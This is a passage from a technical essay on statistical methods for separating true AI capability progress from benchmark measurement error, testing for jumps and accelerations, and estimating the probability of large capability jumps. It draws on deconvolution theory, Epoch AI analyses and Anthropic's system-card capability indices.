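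In practice, the analyst has to estimate φz(s) by averaging exp(isz) over the observed increments. Delaigle and Hall (2010), in *Kernel methods and minimum contrast estimators for empirical deconvolution*, review the standard way of turning the result into a density:

f(x) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−isx) φK(hs) φz(s) / [φe(s) φe(−s)] ds

The extra factor φK(hs) is a weight that falls from 1 at frequency zero to 0 at 1/h and beyond. A common choice is (1 − h²s²)³ for frequencies below 1/h. A larger bandwidth h removes more of the high frequencies and so gives more smoothing.

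The division also requires the distribution of the errors. Delaigle and Hall point out that repeated measurements can supply it, and this works especially well for increments. If an evaluator scores the same system twice with independent errors, the difference between the scores is one error minus another. An observed increment contains the same combination of errors, so the differences between repeated scores provide the denominator directly, without assuming that the errors are normal or even symmetric. These differences include only the kinds of error that vary between the two evaluations.

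The division is impossible at any frequency where the error's characteristic function is zero, and some error distributions have such zeros. For example, if the test setup could put a score anywhere in an 11-point range with equal probability, the case considered in an earlier section, the error's characteristic function is sin(5.5s)/(5.5s), which is zero at regular intervals. Belomestny and Goldenshluger (2019), in *Density deconvolution under general assumptions on the distribution of measurement errors*, developed an estimator for such cases and proved that the zeros need not slow recovery if the true distribution has enough finite moments. Very heavy-tailed progress would not meet that condition.

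### Why normal errors are so hard to remove

Without smoothing, small sampling errors at high frequencies would overwhelm the estimate. An average over N increments has a sampling error of roughly 0.7/√N at most frequencies, and the division multiplies that error by exp(σe²s²). The table gives the resulting error for the running example, treating the increments as independent.

| Frequency s | True value of φw(s) | Multiplier | Error with 12 increments | Error with 10,000 increments |
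|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 55 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 8,100 | 1,700 | 57 |

With twelve increments, the estimate is barely informative at a frequency of 1 and useless at higher frequencies. Reducing the error at a frequency of 2 to half the true value would require about 325,000 increments.

Normally distributed error blurs fine detail so much that very different distributions of progress produce almost the same distribution of scores. If progress came in steps of about 3 points, for example, the density of true increments might have a ripple that repeated every 3 points. In the density of observed increments, that ripple would have 1.2% of its original height, and a ripple that repeated every 2 points would have 0.005%.

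Delaigle and Hall show that the deconvolution estimate has the same bias as an ordinary density estimate from error-free data, so measurement error worsens the estimate only by increasing its variance. The bias is proportional to h², where h is the bandwidth. With normal errors, h must stay above roughly σe√(2/ln N) to keep the variance manageable. This minimum is 0.54 points for a thousand increments and 0.38 for a million, so a thousand times as much data only halves the bias. Each further halving requires squaring the number of increments.

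The shape of the measurement errors strongly affects how much additional data improves the estimate. By Delaigle and Hall's formulas, increasing the number of observations from a thousand to a million divides the mean squared error of the estimated density by about 250 if the data are exact. The same increase divides it by about 8 if each score has a Laplace error, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and by about 4 if each has a normal error.

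Estimating cumulative probabilities is somewhat easier than estimating a density, but it still needs too much data when the measurement errors are normal. Hall and Lahiri found that the estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/√N only if the measurement errors have a very rough distribution, which excludes both the normal and the Laplace. In *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models*, Dattner and Reiser (2018) studied an estimator that calculates the probability below a threshold directly from the ratio of characteristic functions. With normal errors, its accuracy improves only with a power of the logarithm of N, and they explain that no other estimator can achieve a better rate over the same broad class of distributions. An analyst can do better by assuming that progress has a smoother distribution, but avoiding such assumptions was part of the reason for using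 deconvolution.

Dattner and Reiser's simulations used 100 or 500 observations, with errors that had a standard deviation of 20% or 50% of the true variation. In the running example, the combined error in an increment has a standard deviation of 141% of the true variation. They applied their method to estimating the share of people with high blood pressure from imprecise readings. That problem has the same form as estimating the share of releases that exceed a jump threshold, but it is much easier because high blood pressure is common.

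The tails are hard to estimate because a small absolute error can be large relative to a tail probability. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a probability near 50%, but it is almost twice the 0.27% chance that true progress differs from the drift by more than 3 points. This difficulty is not obvious from Hall and Lahiri's result, which concerns absolute error. They found that, when the true values and the errors both center on zero, estimates of cumulative probability improve faster away from zero than close to it.

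The relative error of the estimated density grows quickly toward the tails. In Delaigle and Hall's approximation, the standard error at any point is proportional to the square root of the observed density there. At 3 points from the drift in the running example, the observed density is 4.5 times lower than at the center, but the true density is 90 times lower. The relative error is therefore more than 40 times as large as at the center. The estimate can even be negative there, because the formula doesn't rule out negative values.

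### Subtracting the moments of the error

Variance and kurtosis are easier targets than the full distribution. Hall and Lahiri show that estimates of whole-number moments improve in proportion to 1/√N even when the errors are normal. Because cumulants add, the correction is a subtraction:

process variance = observed variance − 2σe²

process fourth cumulant = observed fourth cumulant − 2κeσe⁴

Here κe is again the excess kurtosis of the errors, which is zero if they are normally distributed. Dividing the corrected fourth cumulant by the square of the corrected variance gives the excess kurtosis of true progress.

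The five invented releases, with scores of 99, 105, 105, 105 and 110, give an impossible estimate of excess kurtosis. Their increments differ from the drift by 4, −2, −2 and 3 points. The average square is 8.25, so subtracting an error variance of 2 leaves an estimated process variance of 6.25, although the true value is 1. The average fourth power is 92.25, which makes the fourth cumulant 92.25 − 3 × 8.25² = −111.9. Normal errors add nothing to the fourth cumulant, so the estimated excess kurtosis of progress is −111.9/6.25², or −2.9, which is below the minimum of −2 for any distribution.

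Series with more than four increments have similar problems. With twelve increments, the corrected variance in the running example has a standard error of about 1.3 points squared around a true value of 1, so it is negative about one time in four. An analyst should report a range of process variances compatible with the data rather than replace a negative estimate with zero.

Kurtosis is even harder to recover. If progress and errors are both normally distributed, the excess kurtosis of N observed increments has a standard error of about √(24/N). In the running example, the observed variance is three times the process variance, so the correction multiplies this standard error by 3² = 9. With twelve increments, the corrected excess kurtosis has a standard error of almost 13, even if the analyst knows both variances exactly. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 2,000 increments,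 or 400 years at five releases a year.

The correction is least reliable when progress is heavy-tailed, which is also when jumps matter most. It would need even more data in that case, because a few extreme increments would dominate the average fourth power. Hall and Lahiri's result for the fourth moment also assumes a finite eighth moment, which a Student's t distribution with eight or fewer degrees of freedom does not have.

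### Thousands of short histories

Standard deconvolution methods assume independent observations, but consecutive increments share an error. Using only every second increment would restore independence at the cost of half the data. The overlap can instead be an advantage, because it allows an analyst to separate progress from error without knowing anything about the error in advance. The change in score over two releases, minus twice the drift, is:

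w(t) + w(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−2)

The change over two releases contains two process shocks but only two errors. If the shocks all have the same distribution, and so do the errors, its characteristic function is φw(s)² φe(s) φe(−s). Dividing this by the characteristic function of the one-release change leaves φw(s). The slope method that Holmes used on animal counts is this comparison applied to variances, and the comparison also works for the fourth cumulant.

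A single short series provides far too little data for this method. In the five invented releases, the two-release changes differ from the drift by 2, −4 and 1 points, so their average square is 7. Subtracting the one-release figure of 8.25 gives an impossible process variance of −1.25.

Economists can use this approach because they have many more histories. The logarithm of a worker's earnings is the sum of a lasting part, which changes with promotions and career changes, and a temporary part, which reflects bonuses, short illnesses and survey errors. Few workers provide more than about a dozen yearly observations. But if the shocks to different workers come from the same distributions, an economist can pool data from thousands of workers to estimate those distributions accurately.

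In 1996 Joel Horowitz and Marianthi Markatou used deconvolution to separate lasting differences in American workers' earnings from temporary variation. The temporary part was not normally distributed, so the chance that a low earner would later become a high earner was much lower than a model with normal distributions implied. Assuming normality would have given reasonably good estimates of both variances but the wrong probability of a large move.

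Stéphane Bonhomme and Jean-Marc Robin later extended deconvolution to models with several hidden components. They separated lasting shocks to earnings from temporary ones and found that both had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the heavy tails in observed earnings changes do not come only from temporary events or survey errors. In their simulations, the estimator worked less well when the true distributions were very skewed or heavy-tailed, even with samples larger than any analyst of frontier AI has.

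Five thousand workers with four yearly changes each provide 20,000 increments. With the variances of the running example, the standard error of the corrected excess kurtosis would be about 0.3 for that sample, compared with about 7 for 36 frontier releases.

Pooling the releases of many AI developers would increase the sample, but releases are less suited to pooling than workers' histories are. A large laboratory and a small one probably differ in how much their progress varies, and pooling unequal variances can make normally distributed progress look heavy-tailed, as pooling scores of unequal precision can. Anderson describes the same problem in ecology, where earlier research on birds had found false heavy tails because it mixed species. Developers also adopt one another's methods and use the same benchmarks, so their shocks and errors are correlated, and a hundred releases contain less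 information than a hundred independent histories would.

Here too, more precise evaluation would help much more than a few additional releases. Halving the standard deviation of the error in the running example to 0.5 points would reduce the observed variance from 3 to 1.5. The number of increments needed to estimate the excess kurtosis of progress with a standard error of 1 would fall from about 2,000 to about 120, and the deconvolution multiplier at a frequency of 2 would fall from 55 to 2.7. Halving the error takes about four times as many independent questions per benchmark.

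## Testing published capability series for jumps and accelerations

A dozen releases are too few to estimate the distribution of jumps, but they may be enough to test whether progress changed around a particular date. Capability can rise once and then continue at its old pace, or the pace itself can increase. In the running example, capability grows by 10 points a year. A one-time gain of 5 points keeps every later release half a year ahead of the old trend. If the pace doubles instead, the lead is also 5 points after six months, but it grows to 10 points after a year and 20 after two. In a state-space model, the one-time gain is a single large w, while the faster pace is a lasting change in the drift.

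### Why slope ratios mislead

Analysts often measure acceleration with a slope ratio, which divides the pace after a chosen date by the pace before it. A one-time jump raises this ratio too. If capability follows a trend of b points a year and jumps by J points just after the chosen date, then T years later the ratio is:

slope ratio = 1 + J/(bT)

In the running example, a 5-point jump gives a ratio of 3.5 after one release, 1.5 after a year and 1.1 after four years. A very high ratio soon after the chosen date is therefore typical of a jump, and it takes later releases to tell whether the pace has changed.

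Chance has a similar effect. The table gives the probability that the slope in the running example appears to at least double, even though the drift never changes. These probabilities are for an analyst who measures the earlier slope over two years and calculates each slope from the first and last scores in its period.

| Releases after the chosen date | Time covered | Chance that the slope appears to double |
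|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.4 years | 6% |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2 years | 0.6% |

An analyst who tries several dates and reports the largest ratio will find false doublings more often than this.

### How soon an acceleration becomes visible

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested acceleration detection on simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 systems appeared over ten years. Their capability rose linearly until 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Each system was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted two joined lines to the frontier, estimating the breakpoint from the data. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

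With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when every system accelerated. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise had a much larger effect. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level.

Regression theory predicts almost exactly this figure. If scores scatter independently around a line, with standard deviation σ and r evenly spaced releases a year, a slope fitted over T years has a standard error of:

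√[12σ²/(rT³)]

The time needed to detect a given change in slope is therefore proportional to σ^(2/3), so an eightfold difference in σ changes it by a factor of four. By the same formula, detecting a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long as detecting a doubling, because the change in slope is three times as large. In the simulations, detection was only slightly faster, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that noise often pushed the ratio past the threshold before the true change could.

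When the researchers simulated steady progress, the method falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose the method never misses a real acceleration, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated. A reported acceleration would then raise that probability to only 40% at the average false-alarm rate, 64% at the lowest rate, and 32% at the highest. The researchers recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

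Real data could produce even more false alarms. The simulated systems scattered independently around their trend, so a lucky release did not affect the next one's score. If real progress follows a random walk, gains persist, and a run of them looks like a steeper slope.

On actual scores since 2023, the method found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so it does not count as a detection. Steady progress would produce a ratio of at least 1.95 slightly more often than one above 2, so the false-alarm rate is at least as high as in the simulations, and the fit alone is weak evidence. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. METR's time horizons give some support, since their doubling time appeared to fall from seven months to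 four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

The break also comes about five months before the first reasoning models. Two joined lines cannot represent a jump, so a jump can appear as an earlier bend. By September 2024, the steeper line was 0.14 units above the extension of the old one, a gap equal to nearly five months of progress at the old pace. A one-time gain of that size in September, with the faster pace beginning only then, would produce the same later scores.

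### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump as well as a bend. It compared eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics problems, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The simplest was a straight line, another had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line with at most one bend. The other five accelerated continuously, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

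Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the early releases, predicted the scores over the next six months, then added one release and repeated the process. This penalizes a flexible curve that fits noise in past scores. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with individual observations left out, to check that the result did not depend on any one release. It prepared the data in four ways. One of them filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

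Three of the four metrics favored acceleration. The pair of separate lines fit those three best, with a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by a slope two to three times as steep. But on any one metric, several of the accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because a steeper straight line implies a constant pace from now on, while the other curves imply that progress will keep speeding up.

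WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. The benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained their systems for. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test for acceleration could easily miss a real change.

Epoch AI used unweighted least squares, which gives imprecise scores as much influence as precise ones. On the ECI, the error is about 0.85 points for o1's score and about 1.5 for o1-mini's. If measurement error were the only reason that scores departed from the curve, o1 should count three times as much as o1-mini. But capability also departs from any smooth curve. If those real departures have a standard deviation of 2 points, each score's weight should be 1/(2² + σe²), where σe is its measurement error, and o1 should count only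 1.3 times as much.

Ignoring the precision of individual scores is therefore more serious for METR's series than for the ECI. The wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon implies an error of about 0.9 doublings, or four months of progress at the pace since 2023. Scores near the end of a series also strongly affect whether the curve appears to bend upward. Leaving out one release at a time partly protects against a single bad score, but not against an error shared by several recent scores.

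### Claude Mythos Preview

The most closely studied single jump appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own development, because the company's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as a critical threshold. It calculated a version of the ECI from about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. These scores are not comparable with the public index.

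Anthropic fitted two lines to the capability scores of its own frontier releases, trying a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. Anthropic described the error bars as quite large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new system well. It named the choice of benchmarks as the greatest source of uncertainty and did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

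One of its checks recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This addresses a bias that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes. When almost no system does well on a new benchmark, the model tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, so the first system to do well can look too capable. If every new release had looked like a break from the trend when it came out, the break at Mythos Preview would mean little.

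Anthropic gave the size of the departure nine days later, in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through its eight frontier releases up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, a lead of 5.1 months at that rate, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, a lead of 0.9 months.

A single jump of that size would explain nearly the whole range of slope ratios. Suppose the earlier releases lay exactly on the trend and capability jumped by 5.8 points at Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, two months earlier, the ratio would be 1 + 5.1/2 = 3.6. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, more than four months earlier, a least-squares fit would give about 1.9, because Opus 4.6 falls between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview and lies on the old trend. Anthropic's ratios for these breakpoints were 4.3 and 1.86. The ratios therefore give no reason to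 prefer a faster pace to a one-time jump.

How certain the jump is depends on the error in the scores. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval it later published for Mythos Preview, 156.19 to 162.84, corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points. But these samples share most of their benchmarks, so they differ less from one another than independent sets would. If a score behaves like an average over benchmarks, its standard deviation across samples containing a share f of them, drawn without replacement, is √[(1 − f)/f] times the standard error. With f at 0.8, that factor is one half, so the standard error would be about 3.4 points.

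| Assumed standard error | 95% interval for the lead of Mythos Preview | Chance of so large a lead from error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.4 to 6.8 months | Under one in 100 million |
| 1.7 points | 2.2 to 8.1 months | 0.03% |
| 3.4 points | −0.8 to 11.0 months | 4% |

With the largest error estimate, 3.4 points, the evidence for a jump is only suggestive. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for comparisons between Anthropic's own systems, because they share many benchmarks and some of the error cancels. Anthropic also notes that earlier releases had followed the trend steadily, which would be unlikely if each score had an independent error that large. But benchmarks measured Mythos Preview less precisely than its predecessors. A real jump is the most likely explanation, but it could represent anywhere from about two to eight months of progress.

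The release date adds some uncertainty too. An early version of Mythos Preview was in internal use from February 24, six weeks before the card appeared. If earlier models had no such delay, dating each system by its first internal use would increase the lead from 5.1 months to about 6.5.

### What later releases added

Anthropic scored the newest systems on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25 when it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on this set, close to the 4.5 points implied by the April figures, so the gap did not depend on using the full set. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, which was between the other two models and again on the old trend.

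A better test came in June with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, up 2.4 points from Mythos Preview's 158.91 nine weeks earlier. The old trend of 13.6 points a year predicts a gain of 2.3. Anthropic concluded that progress was following the earlier trend line, shifted up by the jump at Mythos Preview, and that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

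The estimate supports that reading, but the error bars are wide enough to allow others. If the errors of the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.7 points. The slope ratio of 4.3 corresponds to about 67 points a year, or 11.6 points in nine weeks, and the result is strong evidence against that pace. The ratio of 1.86 corresponds to about 29 points a year, or 5 points in nine weeks, which is only one standard error above the observed gain. If the true errors are twice as large, the result does not clearly exclude even the faster pace. The score for Mythos Preview was also the highest of several snapshots, which may have made the gain look slightly too small.

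Anthropic uses this measurement mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI, on the grounds that AI cannot be accelerating progress if overall progress has not accelerated. This is reasonable, but only if the test would have detected an acceleration. A doubled pace departs from the old trend by 13.6 points a year. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the difference takes about five months to reach two standard errors, and with twice that error, more than nine months. So a comparison made nine weeks after the previous release cannot rule out a doubling.

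Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, a result Anthropic called statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. It was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not see this as a further change of slope, but said the picture was not conclusive. The result also makes the cause of the original jump harder to identify. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi had argued that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger, while Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on it. Size would explain a one-time rise, but an Opus model has now reached the same level, so either the gain from size has spread to other models or size was not the whole explanation.

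Measuring an acceleration well does not identify its cause. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but withheld the details. Its staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. Mythos Preview could not have caused its own jump in capability, and any effect it had on research would appear only in later releases.

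### Could one artifact explain several series?

Several series appear to have accelerated in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They score many of the same systems, and Epoch AI's mathematics index shares FrontierMath and other benchmarks with the ECI. By the formula given earlier for repeated runs, three series whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide as much information as 1.25 independent series.

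Several changes also affected all the series at about the same time. Epoch AI points out that the split between reasoning models and others coincides with more computing power at the time of use and more reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and all three accelerating metrics are concentrated in those fields. If developers trained their systems for tasks that resemble benchmarks, every series could accelerate together while abilities that are harder to test improved at the old pace.

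Some of these changes are arguably real progress, because a system that solves a problem by working on it for longer has still solved it, and users can benefit in the same way. Whether the gain from longer work counts as capability or as a change in test conditions depends on how the analyst defines x. An analyst who wants to exclude that gain can compare systems with the same budget for each task.

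WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which is evidence against an artifact caused by release dates or the choice of systems, since such an artifact should have affected it too. But the result also fits the view that the acceleration is limited to what developers train for. The comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described earlier, found at most a small difference between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't, which is mild evidence against training for particular tests. It cannot exclude a general bias toward easily checked tasks, since both groups contain many of them.

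Anthropic's series relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so leaked public questions are unlikely to explain the jump at Mythos Preview. However, a developer that regularly tracks its internal benchmarks may start to optimize for them. Later systems kept the gain, which rules out a one-off error in scoring Mythos Preview, but a lasting bias toward Anthropic's own tests would look the same as real progress.

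The evidence for acceleration is therefore strongest for programming and mathematics, where separate sets of tasks give the same result, and much weaker for AI capability in general. A long series in a field where computers cannot easily check the answers would be far more informative than another index built from similar benchmarks, which would add little.

### A theoretical limit on early detection

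Better measurement would make detection faster, but there is a limit to how early even perfect data could reveal an acceleration. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress comes in separate "ideas", each of which multiplies capability by 1 + h. Ideas arrive at random, at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power ε. Each idea therefore increases the logarithm of the arrival rate by:

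ℓ = ε log(1 + h)

An observer sees the exact time of every idea and must decide whether the rate is rising in this way or constant. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake at α, the observer needs approximately this many ideas:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. If α is 5%, z is 1.645 and n is about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3). The exponent is −2/3 because the rate drifts further from its starting value with every idea, so the evidence from the kth idea is proportional to ℓ²k² and the total after n ideas is proportional to ℓ²n³. The time needed to detect a change in slope follows the same power law, for much the same reason.

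Acceleration is hardest to detect in time when progress comes in a few large jumps, each from a single idea. With ε at 0.39, Li and colleagues' illustrative value, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the expected time to the explosion is 16 to 20 months. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer needs about 129 ideas to detect the acceleration, and about ten months of the expected time are left. If each raises it by 10%, 29 ideas are enough, but less than six months are left. If each idea doubles capability, less than two months are left after nine ideas.

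These figures are for a very favorable case, in which the observer knows the original rate, how much each idea would raise it, and that any acceleration began at the start of the record. Li and colleagues suggest, without a full proof, that an observer who did not know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the observer does not know the size of the increase and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas is enough. The figures also apply to a single decision, whereas an analyst who tests again after every release needs a stricter rule to avoid false alarms.

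Real capability scores are a much poorer record than the one in this model. A release combines many ideas, its date only roughly reflects when researchers had them, and its score contains measurement error. No analysis of such a record can do better than the ideal observer with the same history. This limit does not apply to someone with other kinds of information, such as direct measurements of the share of a developer's research that AI does.

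## Calculating the probability of a large jump

Anyone preparing for a sudden advance needs its probability within a stated period, which tests for past jumps do not give. An analyst can calculate that probability from the fitted latent model:

1. Define the event. State the threshold in years of trend progress, the time window, and whether the event concerns one release or the total change. In the running example, a gain of more than 5 points (half a year of progress) at the next release has a probability of 0.13%. Capability more than 5 points above the trend after a year of five releases has a probability of 1.3%.
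2. Fit the latent model and draw many sets of its unknowns: the drift, both variances, any tail parameter and the capability of each past release. Draw them together, because a high σw² usually goes with a low σe², and separate draws would combine values that fit the scores badly.
3. For each set, simulate new values of w over the window and add the drift.
4. Count the share of simulated futures in which capability crosses the threshold. This share is the posterior predictive probability, an average over everything the model treats as unknown.
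5. Add measurement error to the simulated capabilities and count again. This second share is the probability that the published scores will appear to show a jump.

The last two figures can differ a lot. After release E of the invented series, which scored 110, the filter estimates capability at 109.18. The next score has a 0.9% chance of exceeding 115, but capability has only a 0.13% chance of rising by more than 5 points. An analyst who used the overall frequency of raw score gains above 5 points would put the chance of a score over 115 at 4%, because that frequency doesn't account for the evidence that E's score was slightly too high.

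Rare events also need many simulations. In 10,000 simulated futures, an event with a probability of 0.27% happens about 27 times, so the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. For much rarer events, it is better to calculate the tail probability by formula within each draw and average the results.

### Uncertainty about the parameters

Using only the best estimate of each parameter makes large jumps look too rare. Farmer and Lafond derived the size of this effect for a random walk with normal shocks and no measurement error. If the analyst estimates the drift and the standard deviation K from m past increments, the forecast error over the next τ periods follows:

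error / K = √(τ + τ²/m) × t(m − 1)

Here t(m − 1) is a Student's t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The first term under the square root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from uncertainty about the drift. The t distribution replaces the normal because the variance is uncertain too.

Suppose twelve capability increments, measured without error, have an estimated standard deviation of 1 point. The chance that the next increment is more than 3 points from the estimated drift is 1.5% if we account for uncertainty in the estimated drift and standard deviation, but 0.27% if we treat both estimates as exact. The chance that capability is more than 5 points from its forecast after five releases is 8.7% with that uncertainty included and 2.5% without it.

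An analyst should also report how much the probability varies between draws. With twelve increments, the 95% interval for the variance is 0.5 to 2.9, so the underlying chance of a change of more than 3 points could be between 0.002% and 7.7%. A forecast of 1.5% based on such a wide range should change a lot when new evidence arrives. Measurement error widens the range further. For the five invented releases, with σe² fixed at 1, the earlier interval for σw² implies a probability between zero and 64%.

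### Why smoothed estimates hide jumps

Raw scores overstate the probability of a large jump because they include measurement noise. Treating smoothed scores as data understates it, because smoothing also removes some of the real variation. The table assumes a long series with the running variances and five releases a year, and counts both increases and decreases.

| Series treated as capability | Variance of increments | More than 3 points from the drift at one release | More than 5 points from the trend after a year |
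|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3 | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| True capability | 1 | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| Smoothed estimates | 0.45 | 0.0007% | 1.4% |

For single releases, smoothed estimates understate the probability about 370 times, a far larger factor than the overstatement in raw scores. Away from the ends of a long series, the variance of smoothed increments is:

σw² × √[q/(q + 4)]

When q = σw²/σe² = 1, smoothed increments keep 1/√5, or about 45%, of the true variance. If the error variance were four times as large, they would keep only 24%.

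A smoothed estimate is an average over all the histories that could have produced the scores. Averaging removes most of the measurement error, but it also removes real variation that can't be located precisely from the scores. The true increments have a variance of 1. The smoothed increments have a variance of 0.45, and the other 0.55 is the remaining uncertainty about each increment. A real jump of 10 points above the drift adds only 4.5 points to the smoothed increment at that release. It also adds 1.7 points to the increments on either side, so part of the jump appears before it happened.

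Drawing complete histories from the model solves this problem. Each history contains a plausible amount of irregular movement, so its increments have the right variance on average. Counting large jumps across many histories gives a probability of 0.27%.

Smoothing distorts the probability less over longer periods because it mostly moves progress between neighboring releases without losing it. Over a year, it understates the probability by less than half.

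### How much each assumption matters

Suppose the observed increments in a long series have a variance of 3, and the analyst is unsure how much of that comes from measurement error. If the error in each score has variance σe², the process variance is 3 − 2σe², so each assumption about σe² implies a different forecast. The table gives the chance that capability is more than 5 points above or below the trend. The t-distributed shocks have five degrees of freedom and the same variance as the normal shocks.

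| Assumed σe² | Implied σw² | One release, normal | One release, t | One year, normal | One year, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.39% | 1.4% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.60% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00006% | 0.13% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | Almost zero | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.48% |

For a single release, the shape of the shock distribution matters most. With σe² at 1, t shocks make a 5-point departure more than 2,000 times as likely as normal shocks do. Over a year, five shocks add up and their sum is closer to normal, so the choice of distribution makes little difference in the first three rows. The assumed error variance then has a much larger effect. Measuring the error better can therefore improve an annual forecast a good deal. It helps less with a forecast for the next release, which also requires a judgment about how heavy the tails are.

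All these figures assume that the drift and the variances stay constant. If progress accelerates further progress, as in the model of Li and colleagues, jumps will be more frequent in the future than they were in the past. An analyst who considers such feedback plausible should include it in the simulated futures, since a larger constant variance would not reproduce it.

### Thresholds beyond every observed increment

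Uncertainty about the tail matters most when the threshold is larger than any increment so far. The next table compares three distributions of w, each with a variance of 1.

| Distance from the drift, more than | Normal | t, five degrees of freedom | t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.6% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 3 points | 0.27% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 points | 0.00006% | 0.13% | 0.32% |
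| 10 points | About 10⁻²¹% | 0.005% | 0.04% |

The three distributions are almost impossible to tell apart for a change of 2 points, a size that appears occasionally in a series of moderate length. For a change of 10 points, the probabilities from the two t distributions differ by a factor of eight, and the normal distribution gives almost no chance of such a change. A short series has almost no data that could favor one of these answers over another, so the forecast mostly reflects the analyst's choice of distribution.

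Counting jumps without assuming a distribution puts only a loose limit on their probability. If twelve releases contain no jump, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a jump is 22% per release. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a jump, or 60 years at five releases a year.

### What records in other series show

Since a single series is so uninformative, researchers have pooled records from many fields. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record-breaking improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. The data end in November 2021, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It measured improvements in the log-odds of the error rate and modeled the improvement after the tth record on a benchmark as:

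log(improvement) = α + β log(t) + ε

Each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a shared distribution. The estimated β was −0.57, which means improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated. When predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, the model had an average error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change.

The residual ε had a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so improvements at the same stage could easily differ by a factor of 50. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that roughly one in 50 improvements is about ten times the usual size. The fitted standard deviation of 1.08 implies a slightly lower rate, about one in 60.

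The model has no separate term for measurement error, so ε includes both measurement error and real variation. If luck produced many records with tiny margins, the typical improvement would be smaller and ordinary advances would look exceptional.

The study's other dataset suggests that measurement error is not the whole explanation. It covers speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible and the times contain little measurement error. The residual variance over the first 50 records was 1.14, almost the same as the 1.16 for machine learning. Real improvements can evidently vary that much even when scores contain little noise, at least in speedrunning.

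Erdil and Sevilla also tried modeling the speedruns with hidden Markov models, which distinguish a hidden state from the observed records. The fitted models tended to have no randomness, much as the state-space models in the polar bear study sometimes estimated a variance of zero. The simple regression did at least as well. A few speedrun series switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, but there were too few cases to test a model of such breaks.

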